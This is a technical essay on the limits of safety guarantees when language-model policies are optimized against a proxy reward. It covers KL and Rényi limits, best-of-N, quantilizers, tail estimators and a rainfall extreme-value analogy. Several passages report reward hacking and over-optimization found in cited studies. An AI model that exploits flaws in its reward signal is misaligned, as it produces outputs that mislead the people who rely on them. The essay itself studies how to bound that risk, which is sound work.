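| KL divergence | Trained, q = 1 in 10,000 | Best-of-N, q = 1 in 10,000 | Trained, q = 1 in a billion | Best-of-N, q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (N = 6) | 16% | 0.06% | 6% | 0.0000006% |
| 5 nats (N = 400) | 62% | 4% | 27% | 0.00004% |
| 10 nats (N = 60,000) | 100% | 99.8% | 52% | 0.006% |

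When q is one in ten thousand, a KL limit of 9.2 nats is enough to allow every answer to be bad, and in general the threshold is ln(1/q) nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why, although it discusses correct answers rather than bad ones. Among all policies that always land in a given set, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence is the base model conditioned on that set. If the set has probability q under the base model, that divergence is ln(1/q). An ordinary language model gives every response some probability, so it can approach this policy but not reach it.

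Best-of-6 and a 1-nat limit differ so much because best-of-N caps the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely each answer becomes. The weight N·(rank)^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-6 makes no answer more than six times as likely. A limit on KL divergence bounds only the average logarithm of that ratio under the new policy. Making bad answers about 1,560 times as likely contributes 7.35 nats for each bad answer, but only 16% of answers are then bad, so the average stays at 1 nat.

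To guarantee at most 1% bad answers, a developer using best-of-6 needs about 1,800 clean answers, while one relying on a 1-nat KL limit needs about 2 × 10⁴⁶.

### What a light-tail certificate would add

Suppose the developers did have a certificate that the base policy's error is sub-Gaussian with a stated σ. The convenient form here is E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(σ²t²/2) for every t, which also makes the average error zero. (For an error with mean zero, the tail version given earlier implies this one, with σ larger by a constant factor.) A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan relates the average error under the trained policy P to the base policy Q: for every positive t,

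t·E_P[X] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(tX)] ≤ K + σ²t²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives

E_P[X] ≤ σ√(2K).

The average error is then at most 1.4σ at 1 nat and 4.5σ at 10 nats. If the only evidence is a clean sample of 30,000, every answer could be bad by any amount under a 10-nat limit.

Zhang and colleagues show how a similar bound on selection fails for heavy tails. Given n heavy-tailed values, their selector picks the largest with probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the mutual information between the values and the choice, which corresponds to K, stays bounded, but the average selected value grows without bound. For a tail of e^(−√x) and a probability of exactly 1/ln n of picking the largest, the average is about 17 at n = 10⁶ and 31 at n = 10¹², while the information stays below 1 nat.

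### KL divergences in real training runs

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) notes that training methods differ in how much KL divergence they produce, and that researchers monitor it because a very large value can indicate a bug.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports the KL divergence from the reference policy for Pythia-1B, a small model trained to summarize text. With an ordinary reward model, the divergence reached 9.2 with a KL penalty and 192.6 without one. If these figures are in nats per response, as is usual, the first is about ln 10,000, so a clean sample of 30,000 summaries from the reference policy would guarantee practically nothing about even the run with the penalty. For the run without it, the developers would need about 10⁸⁴ clean summaries just to rule out that every output is bad.

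The cautious run nevertheless went well. A judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 40.2% of the time, up from 25.6% for the policy before reinforcement learning, whereas the run without a penalty fell to 7.2%. So the worst case is far from what usually happens. One likely reason is that training mostly reinforces answers the policy has sampled. This gives little protection when q is one in ten thousand, since a run that samples a million responses would draw about a hundred bad ones, but if q were one in a billion, it would probably draw none.

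Published divergences often look much smaller because they are averages per token. The divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (Brown, Wells and colleagues, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, 2025). In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the fine-tuning settings tested stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Over a 100-token answer, that could add up to 30 nats, and ruling out p = 1 would then take 32 trillion clean answers.

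Whether KL divergence is measured per response or per token matters even when the figure is very small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a KL divergence that grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on grade-school math problems. With q at one in ten thousand, 0.084 nats per response would allow up to 2% bad answers. If 0.084 were a per-token average over 100 tokens, the total would be 8.4 nats, which would allow up to 94%.

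Behavior can also change substantially when the average difference per token is small. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. Next-token probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after one training method and more than 98% after another. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains from training.

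K is also usually estimated from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) shows that one widely used estimator can have an extremely large variance, and that computing the exact divergence at each token position of the sampled responses reduces that variance. If a policy produces an extreme answer one time in a thousand, a batch of 100 responses misses it 90% of the time, and a plain average over that batch leaves out its contribution to the divergence.

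There may be no value of K that is safe in general. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) concludes from summarization experiments that the usable amount of KL divergence varies with model size. The experiments had only one run per setting, so some of that variation could be chance.

### Optimizing less, with a cap on the likelihood ratio

Developers can limit the likelihood ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with quantilizers, which MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer ranks the actions from a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction s.

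For the chatbot, this could mean picking at random from the answers whose proxy scores are in the top 10%. Each of those answers becomes ten times as likely, and all others become impossible. A bad answer with base probability q therefore has probability at most q/s, which is 0.1% when q is one in ten thousand. If only the top 1% are kept, the bound is 1%. By the same argument, for any non-negative measure of harm, a top-10% quantilizer has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a top-1% quantilizer at most a hundred times. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

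A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, defends the assumption behind this by arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is more skeptical, because it isn't clear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to estimate its expected cost. It also warns that a developer who keeps shrinking s will see performance improve until it fails, possibly quite suddenly. The first objection is weaker for a chatbot, because the base policy is an obvious candidate for the trusted distribution and a clean sample gives an upper limit on q. The warning about shrinking s still applies, since at s = one in ten thousand the guarantee from 30,000 clean answers is gone, and the proxy scores need not show it.

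MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A top-10% quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and these factors multiply across decisions. Over four decisions in a row, it can make a particular combination of actions 10,000 times as likely.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies milder versions of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N chooses among the candidates at random, favoring higher scores by an adjustable amount. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. The paper's formula for its density implies that no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely, so a clean sample limits the rate of bad answers to (μ + 1)·q. The paper also gives an algorithm for tuning such methods to the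 point where true utility peaks. The tuning uses measured true rewards, so it can't account for a defect too rare to have appeared in the measurements.

### Rényi limits

Zhang and colleagues propose a limit for training that sits between KL divergence and a hard cap. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1))·ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

As α falls to 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Because the ratio is raised to a power, a huge ratio adds a lot to the divergence even on a tiny set of responses. The policy in the first section that raised the frequency of a one-in-10¹² event to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8 nats.

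The data-processing inequality also holds for Rényi divergence, so a clean sample again gives a guarantee with no tail assumption. If q is one in ten thousand, a 1-nat limit allows 1.3% bad answers at order 2 and 0.06% at order 10, compared with 16% for KL. If q is one in a billion and the limit is 10 nats, order 2 allows 0.5%, compared with 52% for KL. An order-2 limit of 1 nat is also stricter than a KL limit of 1 nat, and permits roughly best-of-5.

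Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under such a limit. It gives zero probability to answers scoring below a threshold t and reweights the rest in proportion to (score − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 2, the weight rises linearly with the score above the threshold, whereas under a KL limit it rises exponentially. As α grows, the exponent goes to zero, so the weights above the threshold become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

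Their main theorem for training limits the average reward. It assumes that the base policy's reward, measured from its mean, has a tail no heavier than 2e^(−(x/C)^θ), with C and θ stated (strictly, C bounds a closely related norm). Then any policy with Rényi divergence D_α from the base policy gains at most

C·(2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends on α and θ. This covers heavy tails with θ below 1, for which a KL limit gives no bound at all. But the developers must supply C and θ, and a finite sample can't certify either. The theorem also excludes power laws, and its bound stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it's too loose to be useful for very small limits.

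With the order-2 Rényi divergence D₂, a weaker assumption is enough: the base policy's error must have finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error then rises by at most s·√(e^(D₂) − 1), where s is the standard deviation of that error. This bound applies to the power law with a = 3. It limits the rise to 1.3 standard deviations at 1 nat, but to only 148 at 10 nats. The bound also requires the true standard deviation, which errors too rare to appear in the sample can make arbitrarily large.

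In Zhang and colleagues' own training runs, scores from a separate reward model held up better under Rényi limits than under KL limits.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) penalizes only responses outside the region covered by the reward model's training data, instead of limiting the policy's overall KL divergence. In its experiments, this avoided over-optimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did. This is a sensible way to use a limited sample, but the protection depends on identifying the region correctly, which the 3/n calculation doesn't certify.

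### The price of caution

With Gaussian scores, a top-10% quantilizer's answers average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold narrowing requires ten times as many clean answers for the same guarantee. If the reward model is good far into the tail, a developer who stays within what the sample can guarantee gives up those improvements and gets no benefit in return.

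KL penalties can also make results worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the model close to the base model's mixture of genuine solutions and reward hacks, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach. In the summarization study above, a reward model trained to be pessimistic gave better results without the penalty (a 40.8% win rate at a KL divergence of 114) than with it (36.0% at 11.6).

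Sometimes the penalty gives no protection either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge model that scores answers without reasoning first, and found similar reward hacking at every weight.

### How often is not how bad

All the sample-based guarantees above limit the frequency of bad answers. If the harm from one answer has a known maximum H, then a limit of p on the frequency limits the average harm from bad answers to p·H. Without a maximum, it doesn't limit the average. Taylor's guarantee on average harm has the same gap, because it compares the quantilizer with the base policy. If a single answer can do arbitrarily large harm, no finite sample gives an upper limit on the base policy's average harm.

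Suppose 30,000 sampled answers were all clean, and at most 1% of users get a bad answer under best-of-100. If each bad answer has an error of 10, bad answers add at most 0.1 to the average error. If each has an error of a million, they can add 10,000. The 30,000 clean answers are equally probable in both cases.

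## Simulations in which the true tail is known

To estimate how large the unseen errors might be, a developer has to extrapolate. The usual method fits a curve to the largest values in the sample and assumes that the tail follows it further out. Contamination can break that assumption without showing up in the sample. But the standard tools often fail even without contamination. In simulations that draw data from a distribution with a known tail, they often don't recover that tail, even with tens of thousands of draws.

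### The extreme value theorems

Suppose we draw n values, record the largest, and repeat this many times. For most familiar distributions, the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes as n grows. *Theory of Financial Risk* describes the Fréchet distribution for power laws, the Gumbel distribution for tails that fall faster than every power law, and a third type for bounded variables.

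The Gumbel class contains both heavy and light tails. It includes the Gaussian and the exponential, which are light, but also the lognormal and e^(−√x), which are heavy even though they fall faster than every power law. Even a perfect method for identifying the class therefore couldn't certify that the proxy's errors are light-tailed.

A second theorem covers everything above a high threshold u, rather than just the maximum. For the same distributions, the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

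P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For a power law, ξ is 1/a. For the Gumbel class, ξ is zero and the formula becomes e^(−y/β). For bounded variables with the third type of limit, ξ is negative. An analyst picks u, fits β and ξ to the values above it, and uses the formula to estimate the probability of values larger than any in the sample. The theorem guarantees a good approximation if u is high enough, but it doesn't determine how high u must be.

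### The Hill estimator

The most popular estimator of the tail index uses only the k largest values and the next one down. If X₍₁₎ is the largest value, X₍₂₎ the second largest and so on, the Hill estimate is

â = 1 / [ (1/k)·Σ ln( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎ ) ], summed over i = 1 to k.

The logarithm of a power-law variable with tail index a is exponential with rate a, so the logarithms exceed the threshold's logarithm by 1/a on average (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, 2011).

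Suppose the five largest errors in a sample are 10, 7, 6, 5.5 and 5. With k = 4, the logarithms of the ratios to 5 are 0.69, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.10. They average 0.33, so the estimate is 3.1. If the largest error were 20 instead of 10, the estimate would be 2.0. For exact power-law data the standard error is roughly a/√k, so with k = 100 it is about 10% of the estimate.

The formula returns a positive number for any sample with distinct positive values at the top, whether or not the tail is a power law. Fedotenkov (2014), in *A Note on the Bootstrap Method*, warns that it gives misleading results for distributions whose moments are all finite. For example, with a large sample of exponential data with a scale of 1, the estimate is about 3.1 if the analyst uses the top 10% of values, 5.5 for the top 1% and 7.8 for the top 0.1%. An analyst who used only the top 10% would report a power law with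 an index of about 3.

The estimate also depends on where zero is, because the formula uses ratios. This matters for reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every value changes the top-10% estimate for exponential data from 3.1 to 13.2. For a power law with a = 3, the same shift changes it from 3.0 to 12.7. The shift does not change the true tail index, but an analyst would have to look much further into the tail to see it.

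Fedotenkov's simulations concern a different tool, the 2013 test for finite moments that Klar mentions. If a mean is infinite, the sample average tends to keep growing as the sample does, so small subsamples usually have lower averages than the full sample. The test draws many small subsamples and rejects a finite mean if too few of them have averages close to the full sample's. For higher moments, it first raises the data to a power. Fedotenkov ran it on 10,000 lognormal samples of 200 values each. All moments of a lognormal are finite, so every rejection was a mistake. The test never rejected a finite first moment, but it rejected a finite second moment in 0.2% of samples, a finite third in 2.43% and a finite fourth in 6.47%. Fedotenkov also proves that, with small enough subsamples, the test will reject any fixed sample at some power, because the largest value dominates the average as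 the power grows.

### Choosing the threshold

The estimate is noisy when k is small because it depends on only a few values. A larger k makes it steadier but includes values from the middle of the distribution, where the tail formula doesn't hold. Analysts usually plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, where they expect both bias and noise to be small.

Weron (2001), in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, tested the Hill estimator on stable laws, the distributions that keep their shape when independent copies are added together. A stable law with an index of 2, the maximum, is Gaussian. One with a lower index has infinite variance and a power-law tail with that index. Weron drew 10,000 values from a symmetric stable law with an index of 1.8. The Hill plot, which shows the index estimated from the k largest values, was flat at about 2.85 for k between 200 and 400. The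 estimate came close to 1.8 only when k was below 50.

At k = 300, the standard error formula gives about 0.16, but the estimated index is off by more than 1. This overestimate is dangerous because it makes the tail look lighter than it is. With an index of 2.85, a developer would expect the worst error to grow fivefold between ten thousand and a million candidates, but with the true index of 1.8 it grows about thirteenfold.

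More data helped less than one might expect. With a million draws, the estimates for the 1.8 law were good only up to k = 400, or 0.04% of the sample. With 10,000 draws from the law with index 1.95, the flat stretch gave estimates of 4.4 to 4.6, and no k gave the right answer. With 100 million draws, estimates for that law fell below 2 only when Weron used fewer than the top 20,000 draws. *Extreme value theory based confidence intervals* (2019) repeats the simulation with samples of 5,000 and also finds no intermediate k that works when the index is high.

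For tail indices of 1 and 1.5, the Hill estimates from 10,000 draws were within about 0.1 of the truth. But a low index doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Cooke and colleagues compare a pure power law with a Burr distribution, which approaches a power law only gradually. Both have a tail index of 1. The Hill plot for the pure power law settles near 1, but the correct index can't be read off the Burr plot.

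### Reading the tail from a plot

A quantile or rank plot shows more of the sample. The analyst sorts the values and plots size against rank, both on logarithmic scales. Data from a power law with index a form a straight line with slope −1/a, while exponential data form a curve. *Theory of Financial Risk* shows both for 5,000 synthetic draws, one set exponential and the other from a power law with index 3, and notes that the exponential points also look approximately straight.

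The power law and the exponential differ little between the top 10% and the top 1%, where their values grow by factors of 2.15 and 2. The difference is clearer between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, where the factors are 2.15 and 1.5, but a sample of 5,000 has only five points in the top 0.1%.

A mean-excess plot shows how far values above a threshold exceed it on average. For an exponential with scale 1, the average excess is 1 at every threshold. For a power law with a = 3, it is half the threshold, so the plot is a rising line. Cooke and colleagues also sum the data in random groups of 10 or 50 and plot the sums. If the variance is infinite, the plot should keep much the same shape, but for lighter tails its slope falls sharply.

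They tried this with 5,000 draws from a power law with a = 2 and from a distribution with tail e^(−√x). The power law has infinite variance, while the second distribution has finite moments of every order, yet their plots behaved similarly. The two distributions also nearly agree at the edge of a sample this size, where one draw in 5,000 exceeds 71 under the power law and 73 under the second. But one draw in a million exceeds 1,000 under the power law and only 191 under the second, and one in a billion exceeds about 32,000 under the power law and 429 under the second.

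### How many observations does it take?

*On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* (Heyde and Kou, 2004) examines why researchers in finance and telecommunications couldn't agree on whether their data had exponential or power-law tails. It concludes that the distinction is "surprisingly difficult" to make with popular methods and that a clear answer requires particularly large samples.

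We can use the generalized Pareto fit to estimate roughly how large the sample must be. With k values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Telling an exponential tail from a power law with a = 3, with a 5% chance of error either way, then takes about 130 values above the threshold. If a = 10, it takes about 1,200. If the formula is accurate only in the top 1% of the distribution, the whole sample must contain about 13,000 draws in the first case and 120,000 in the second. These estimates hold only if the tail is one of these two types and the analyst has chosen a good threshold.

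It also assumes independent draws. In *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2003) built synthetic series in which large values cluster in time, as they do in financial markets. Some had power-law tails and others had stretched-exponential tails, of the form e^(−(x/d)^c) with c below 1. For moderate sample sizes, the two could not be reliably distinguished by fitting the maxima of successive blocks. The generalized Pareto fit did better, but still lacked power when the dependence was strong. They also cite a 1997 result by Kearns and Pagan, in which the Hill estimator's standard deviation for one such process was seven to eight times the textbook figure. A chatbot developer who samples many answers to each of a few prompts could have a similar problem, since those answers are likely to share errors.

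In this case, even unlimited care with thresholds wouldn't help, because a stretched exponential can imitate a power law as closely as one likes over any finite range. Above a threshold u, the stretched exponential can take the form

P(X > x, given X > u) = exp( −(a/c)·[(x/u)^c − 1] ),

which approaches (x/u)^(−a) as c goes to zero. With a = 3 and c = 0.01, the probability of exceeding ten times the threshold is 0.00092, compared with 0.00100 for the power law. Both tails are heavy, so confusing them wouldn't produce a false certificate, but it would produce a wrong forecast of the worst error. On a real record of 28,415 daily returns from the Dow Jones index, Malevergne and colleagues could not determine the exact form of the far tail.

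### Simulated best-of-N searches

Gui and colleagues simulated the search itself for every combination of three distributions of utility, nine types of error and six correlations between proxy and utility, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 settings, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and recorded the true utility of the winner at budgets up to N = 512.

In the 54 main settings, utility is uniformly distributed, and therefore bounded, with a standard deviation of 1. Student-t errors have a tail index equal to their degrees of freedom. With 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, utility rose and then fell at all six correlations, while 10 degrees of freedom was a borderline case. Gaussian errors produced no declines, and Laplace errors produced none that were statistically supported.

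With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at N = 512. Each of these settings involved about ten million candidates of known utility, so noise doesn't explain why utility didn't fall. The fall their theorem predicts occurs at larger N. In theory, the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30.

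They also give a rule that predicts the peak at about 1/P(T > √ν) candidates, where T is a Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the rule gives 4, 11 and 26 candidates, while exact calculations for one simple case give 5, 11 and 22 to 24. For 30 degrees of freedom, the rule gives about 330,000, so a search through ten million candidates would go well past the peak.

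A better proxy delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 candidates and the loss by 512 candidates was only 0.018, which a smaller experiment could easily have missed.

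Twelve further settings used Gaussian errors whose spread depended on utility. Utility declined in four of the six settings where bad answers had the noisiest scores. In the worst case, it fell 1.94 from its peak and ended below what a random choice would give. In one setting where utility declined, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 83%. All of these errors were light-tailed, so even a perfect tail estimator would have passed them.

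### Many small errors do not guarantee a Gaussian tail

A developer might hope to avoid estimating the tail by appealing to the central limit theorem. If a reward model's error is the sum of many small, independent mistakes, it should be close to Gaussian, and Gaussians have light tails.

The central limit theorem applies to independent terms from one distribution with finite variance. As the number of terms grows, the probability that their sum lies within any fixed number of standard deviations of its mean approaches the Gaussian value. But for a given number of terms, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probability of a very large sum is close to the Gaussian one, and best-of-N searches that region.

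Suppose each term has standard deviation σ and a power-law tail with index a above 2. The easiest way to get an enormous sum is for a single term to be enormous, and there are N terms that could be. So for large x,

P(sum > x) ≈ N·P(one term > x).

The sum therefore keeps the tail index of its terms, however many there are. The Gaussian part falls roughly as e^(−x²/(2Nσ²)). Setting the two equal and keeping only the leading terms gives the point where the power law takes over:

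x ≈ σ·√( (a − 2)·N·ln N ).

The standard deviation of the sum is σ√N, so the crossover lies about √((a − 2)·ln N) standard deviations out, a distance that grows very slowly with N.

*A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics* (2026) includes an example with 100 terms, each with density (3/2)·(1 + |x|)^(−4), so a = 3. Each term's standard deviation is 1, and the sum's is 10. The sum's exact distribution has a Gaussian center and a power-law tail. Compared directly, the Gaussian and power-law tail formulas cross at about 2.9 standard deviations. With a million terms, the crossover moves out only to about 4.4.

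The Gaussian forecast quickly becomes useless beyond the crossover. The sum of 100 terms exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 20,000 draws, whereas a Gaussian would do so about eight times in 10²⁴. In an ordinary sample of 1,000, the largest error would be around 4 standard deviations, close to the Gaussian forecast of 3.1. In a search through a million candidates, it would be around 37, while the Gaussian forecast is 4.8.

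*Tails of probability density for sums of random independent variables* states the general rule that the far tail of a finite sum is exactly Gaussian only if every term is Gaussian. Otherwise the non-Gaussian part moves further out as the number of terms grows, but never disappears. That part can be lighter than a Gaussian tail, for instance when all the terms are bounded. If every term is light-tailed, so is the sum, even if the terms are dependent. So the argument can work, but only if the developer already knows that no individual mistake has a heavy tail.

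### Four tails that give the same estimate

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 errors, computes the Hill estimate at k = 300 and gets about 2.9. At least four quite different distributions would typically produce that estimate. The table shows the estimate each would typically give at k = 50, and how much the worst error would grow if the developer searched a million candidates.

| True distribution | Tail | Estimate at k = 300 | Estimate at k = 50 | Growth of worst error, 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
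|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable law, index 1.8 | heavy | 2.9 | 2.0 | 13 times |
| Power law, a = 2.85 | heavy | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5 times |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.91 for ln X | heavy | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 times |
| Exponential, scale 1, shifted down by 1.4 | light | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 times |

At k = 50 the estimates separate, but each now has a standard error of about 14%. A sample would usually be enough to distinguish the stable law from the exponential, but not the lognormal from the power law.

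Analysts can identify the tail more reliably when they only have to choose among a few candidate distributions. For example, tail estimates for stable laws and Student-t distributions are biased in opposite directions. *Exploiting tail shape biases to discriminate between stable and student t alternatives* (2018) uses this difference to tell the two apart, and finds that financial returns look like Student-t data with finite variance.

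A chatbot developer could prepare in the same way by simulating each candidate distribution at the planned sample size to see which ones a tool would fail to distinguish. This would show how the tool fails on the distributions the developer included, but not which of them, if any, produced the real errors. A Gaussian with a tiny power-law contamination would be missing from most lists, and the contamination proof shows that including it would hardly help.

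## Rainfall records that looked light-tailed until they grew longer

Nobody knows the true tail of daily rainfall, but some rain gauges have run for more than 150 years, so hydrologists can cut a long record into short pieces and check what tail each piece suggests. To keep a dam's chance of overtopping in 100 years to at most 1%, engineers must design for a storm that comes about once in 10,000 years, often with only a few decades of data. For a long time, they usually extrapolated from those data with a light-tailed distribution, which fitted their short records well.

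### Gumbel or Fréchet

Hydrologists often keep only the wettest day of each year and fit the generalized extreme value distribution to these annual maxima:

P(annual maximum ≤ x) = exp( −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) ).

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the generalized Pareto formula. The shape parameter is positive for the Fréchet type, zero for the Gumbel distribution (whose upper tail is exponential), and negative if rainfall has an upper limit.

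The Gumbel distribution was the usual choice. Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, suggests some reasons: the calculations are simple, the fit appears as a straight line on a standard plot, and the maxima of many common distributions converge to it. The Gumbel distribution also gives lower design values than any Fréchet-type distribution, so designs based on it carry the highest risk.

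Koutsoyiannis collected 169 records from Europe and the United States, each covering at least 100 years. Fitting each record separately gave estimates of the shape parameter ξ from −0.08 to 0.37, with an average of 0.10, and 92% of the estimates were positive. To test whether the spread came from climate or chance, Koutsoyiannis simulated 169 records of the same lengths from a single distribution with ξ = 0.103. The simulated estimates varied almost exactly as much as the real ones, so the stations could plausibly share one shape.

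Koutsoyiannis divided each station's maxima by a corrected version of their average and pooled the results into one record of 18,065 station-years. Four fitting methods gave shape parameters from 0.09 to 0.15. He recommended 0.15, because the other three fits fell below the observed values at return periods above 500 years.

The choice of curve barely matters for a city drain. With parameters fitted to the pooled record, the Gumbel curve and the ξ = 0.15 curve both put the 10-year rainfall at about 1.5 times the average annual maximum. For the 10,000-year rainfall, the Gumbel curve gives 3.5 times the average and the ξ = 0.15 curve gives 5.5. The fit with the lowest shape parameter gives 4.6, so estimates still differ widely even with 18,065 station-years of data.

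A short record would usually not have revealed the heavy tail. In Koutsoyiannis's simulations with a true shape parameter of 0.15, a standard test failed to reject the light-tailed Gumbel distribution in 75% of 30-year samples.

### The same result from 15,137 stations

*The battle of extreme value distributions* (Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, 2013) extended the analysis to 15,137 records from around the world, between 40 and 163 years long. In records of 40 to 50 years, the average shape was 0.077 and 72% of estimates were positive. In records of more than 120 years, the average was 0.116 and 91% were positive.

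The records within each of these groups still varied in length. To compare records of exactly equal length, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis took the 5,049 records of at least 80 years, cut them into pieces of 10 to 115 years and estimated a shape for each piece. The average followed the curve

average ξ ≈ 0.114 − 0.69·L^(−0.98),

where L is the length in years. This gives 0.04 for ten-year pieces, 0.09 for thirty years and 0.11 for a hundred. The standard deviation of the estimates falls from about 0.30 at ten years to 0.10 at a hundred.

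So once short records reach 30 years, errors in the estimated shape come mostly from scatter. The average estimate is fairly close to its limit by then, but about three stations in ten would still appear to have a maximum possible rainfall. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis estimate that with unlimited records, the shapes would follow a normal distribution with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.045, and only about one station in 200 would have a negative shape, which implies a maximum. A shape of 0.114 corresponds to a tail index of about 9, a much lighter tail than the a = 3 used in earlier examples.

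### Is it really a power law?

Annual maxima can have a positive ξ even when daily rainfall does not follow a power law, as one of Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis's own calculations shows. They took a typical station with 87 rainy days a year and supposed that its daily rainfall had a stretched-exponential tail. In theory, the distribution of the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, with ξ = 0, as the number of rainy days grows. But for the maximum of 87 days, the matching ξ is 0.10, close to the worldwide average. Even with ten million draws, the distribution of the maximum had not converged satisfactorily to the Gumbel.

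Papalexiou later argued for this explanation. *Daily precipitation with stretched-exponential tails could explain the statistics of observed annual maxima* (Marra and Papalexiou, 2022) finds that stretched-exponential and generalized Pareto tails are equivalent within the uncertainty of the observations, but that the stretched exponential describes about seven times as much of the data. *Non-asymptotic Weibull tails explain the statistics of extreme daily precipitation* (Marra, Amponsah and Papalexiou, 2023) develops the argument further. A stretched exponential is still heavy-tailed, so this explanation doesn't support the light-tailed model, though it does lower the forecasts for the very rarest storms.

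Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, analysed all days above a high threshold instead of annual maxima. In 113 records covering 1900 to 2011, the average shape again rose with record length, toward limits between 0.06 and 0.10 depending on the season. They suggest that a changing climate may produce some of this heaviness. Suppose rainfall has an exponential tail in any given period, e^(−λx), but the rate λ varies between periods according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Averaging over λ gives

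P(X > x) = (1 + x/b)^(−a),

which is a power law. A short record may cover too few of these periods to show it. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot whose errors are light-tailed for each kind of prompt but vary in scale between kinds.

Mixing light-tailed processes can also make their combined tail look heavy. *Apparent heavy tails of sub-daily precipitation explained by the coexistence of lighter-tailed processes* (Marra, Dallan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for rain measured over periods shorter than a day. Suppose rainfall is exponentially distributed in every storm, with mean 1 in nine storms out of ten and mean 3 in the rest. The average excess over a threshold is then 1.2 at a threshold of zero, 1.6 at 2 and 2.2 at 4. This average rises much as it would for a power law, but it never exceeds 3.

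The most direct recent challenge comes from Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*. They used a neural network to simulate 10,560 years of weather for the contiguous United States. When they fitted only the 499 wettest days at each location, 56% of the shape parameters were negative. Raising the threshold lowered the shape parameters further, and fits to annual maxima gave 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfalls well above those in the simulated record. This suggests that the annual maxima used in the earlier surveys include too many ordinary wet days and make the tail look heavier than it is.

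However, the network was trained on about 65 years of reconstructed weather. Generating 10,560 years gives a very precise estimate of the tail of the network's output, but Paciorek and Cooley acknowledge that this tail may be lighter than that of real rain. They add that checking the most extreme events against reality is by definition difficult or impossible. The network's grid cells are also about 100 km across, and averaging over that area smooths out local downpours that a gauge would record.

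### Vargas, December 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in a day at Maiquetía airport, in the Vargas region on Venezuela's coast, almost three times the previous record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) cites an estimate of 30,000 deaths. ADRC's disaster-database entry *Venezuela (Bolivarian Republic of)* reports unofficial estimates between 25,000 and 50,000, although very few bodies were recovered.

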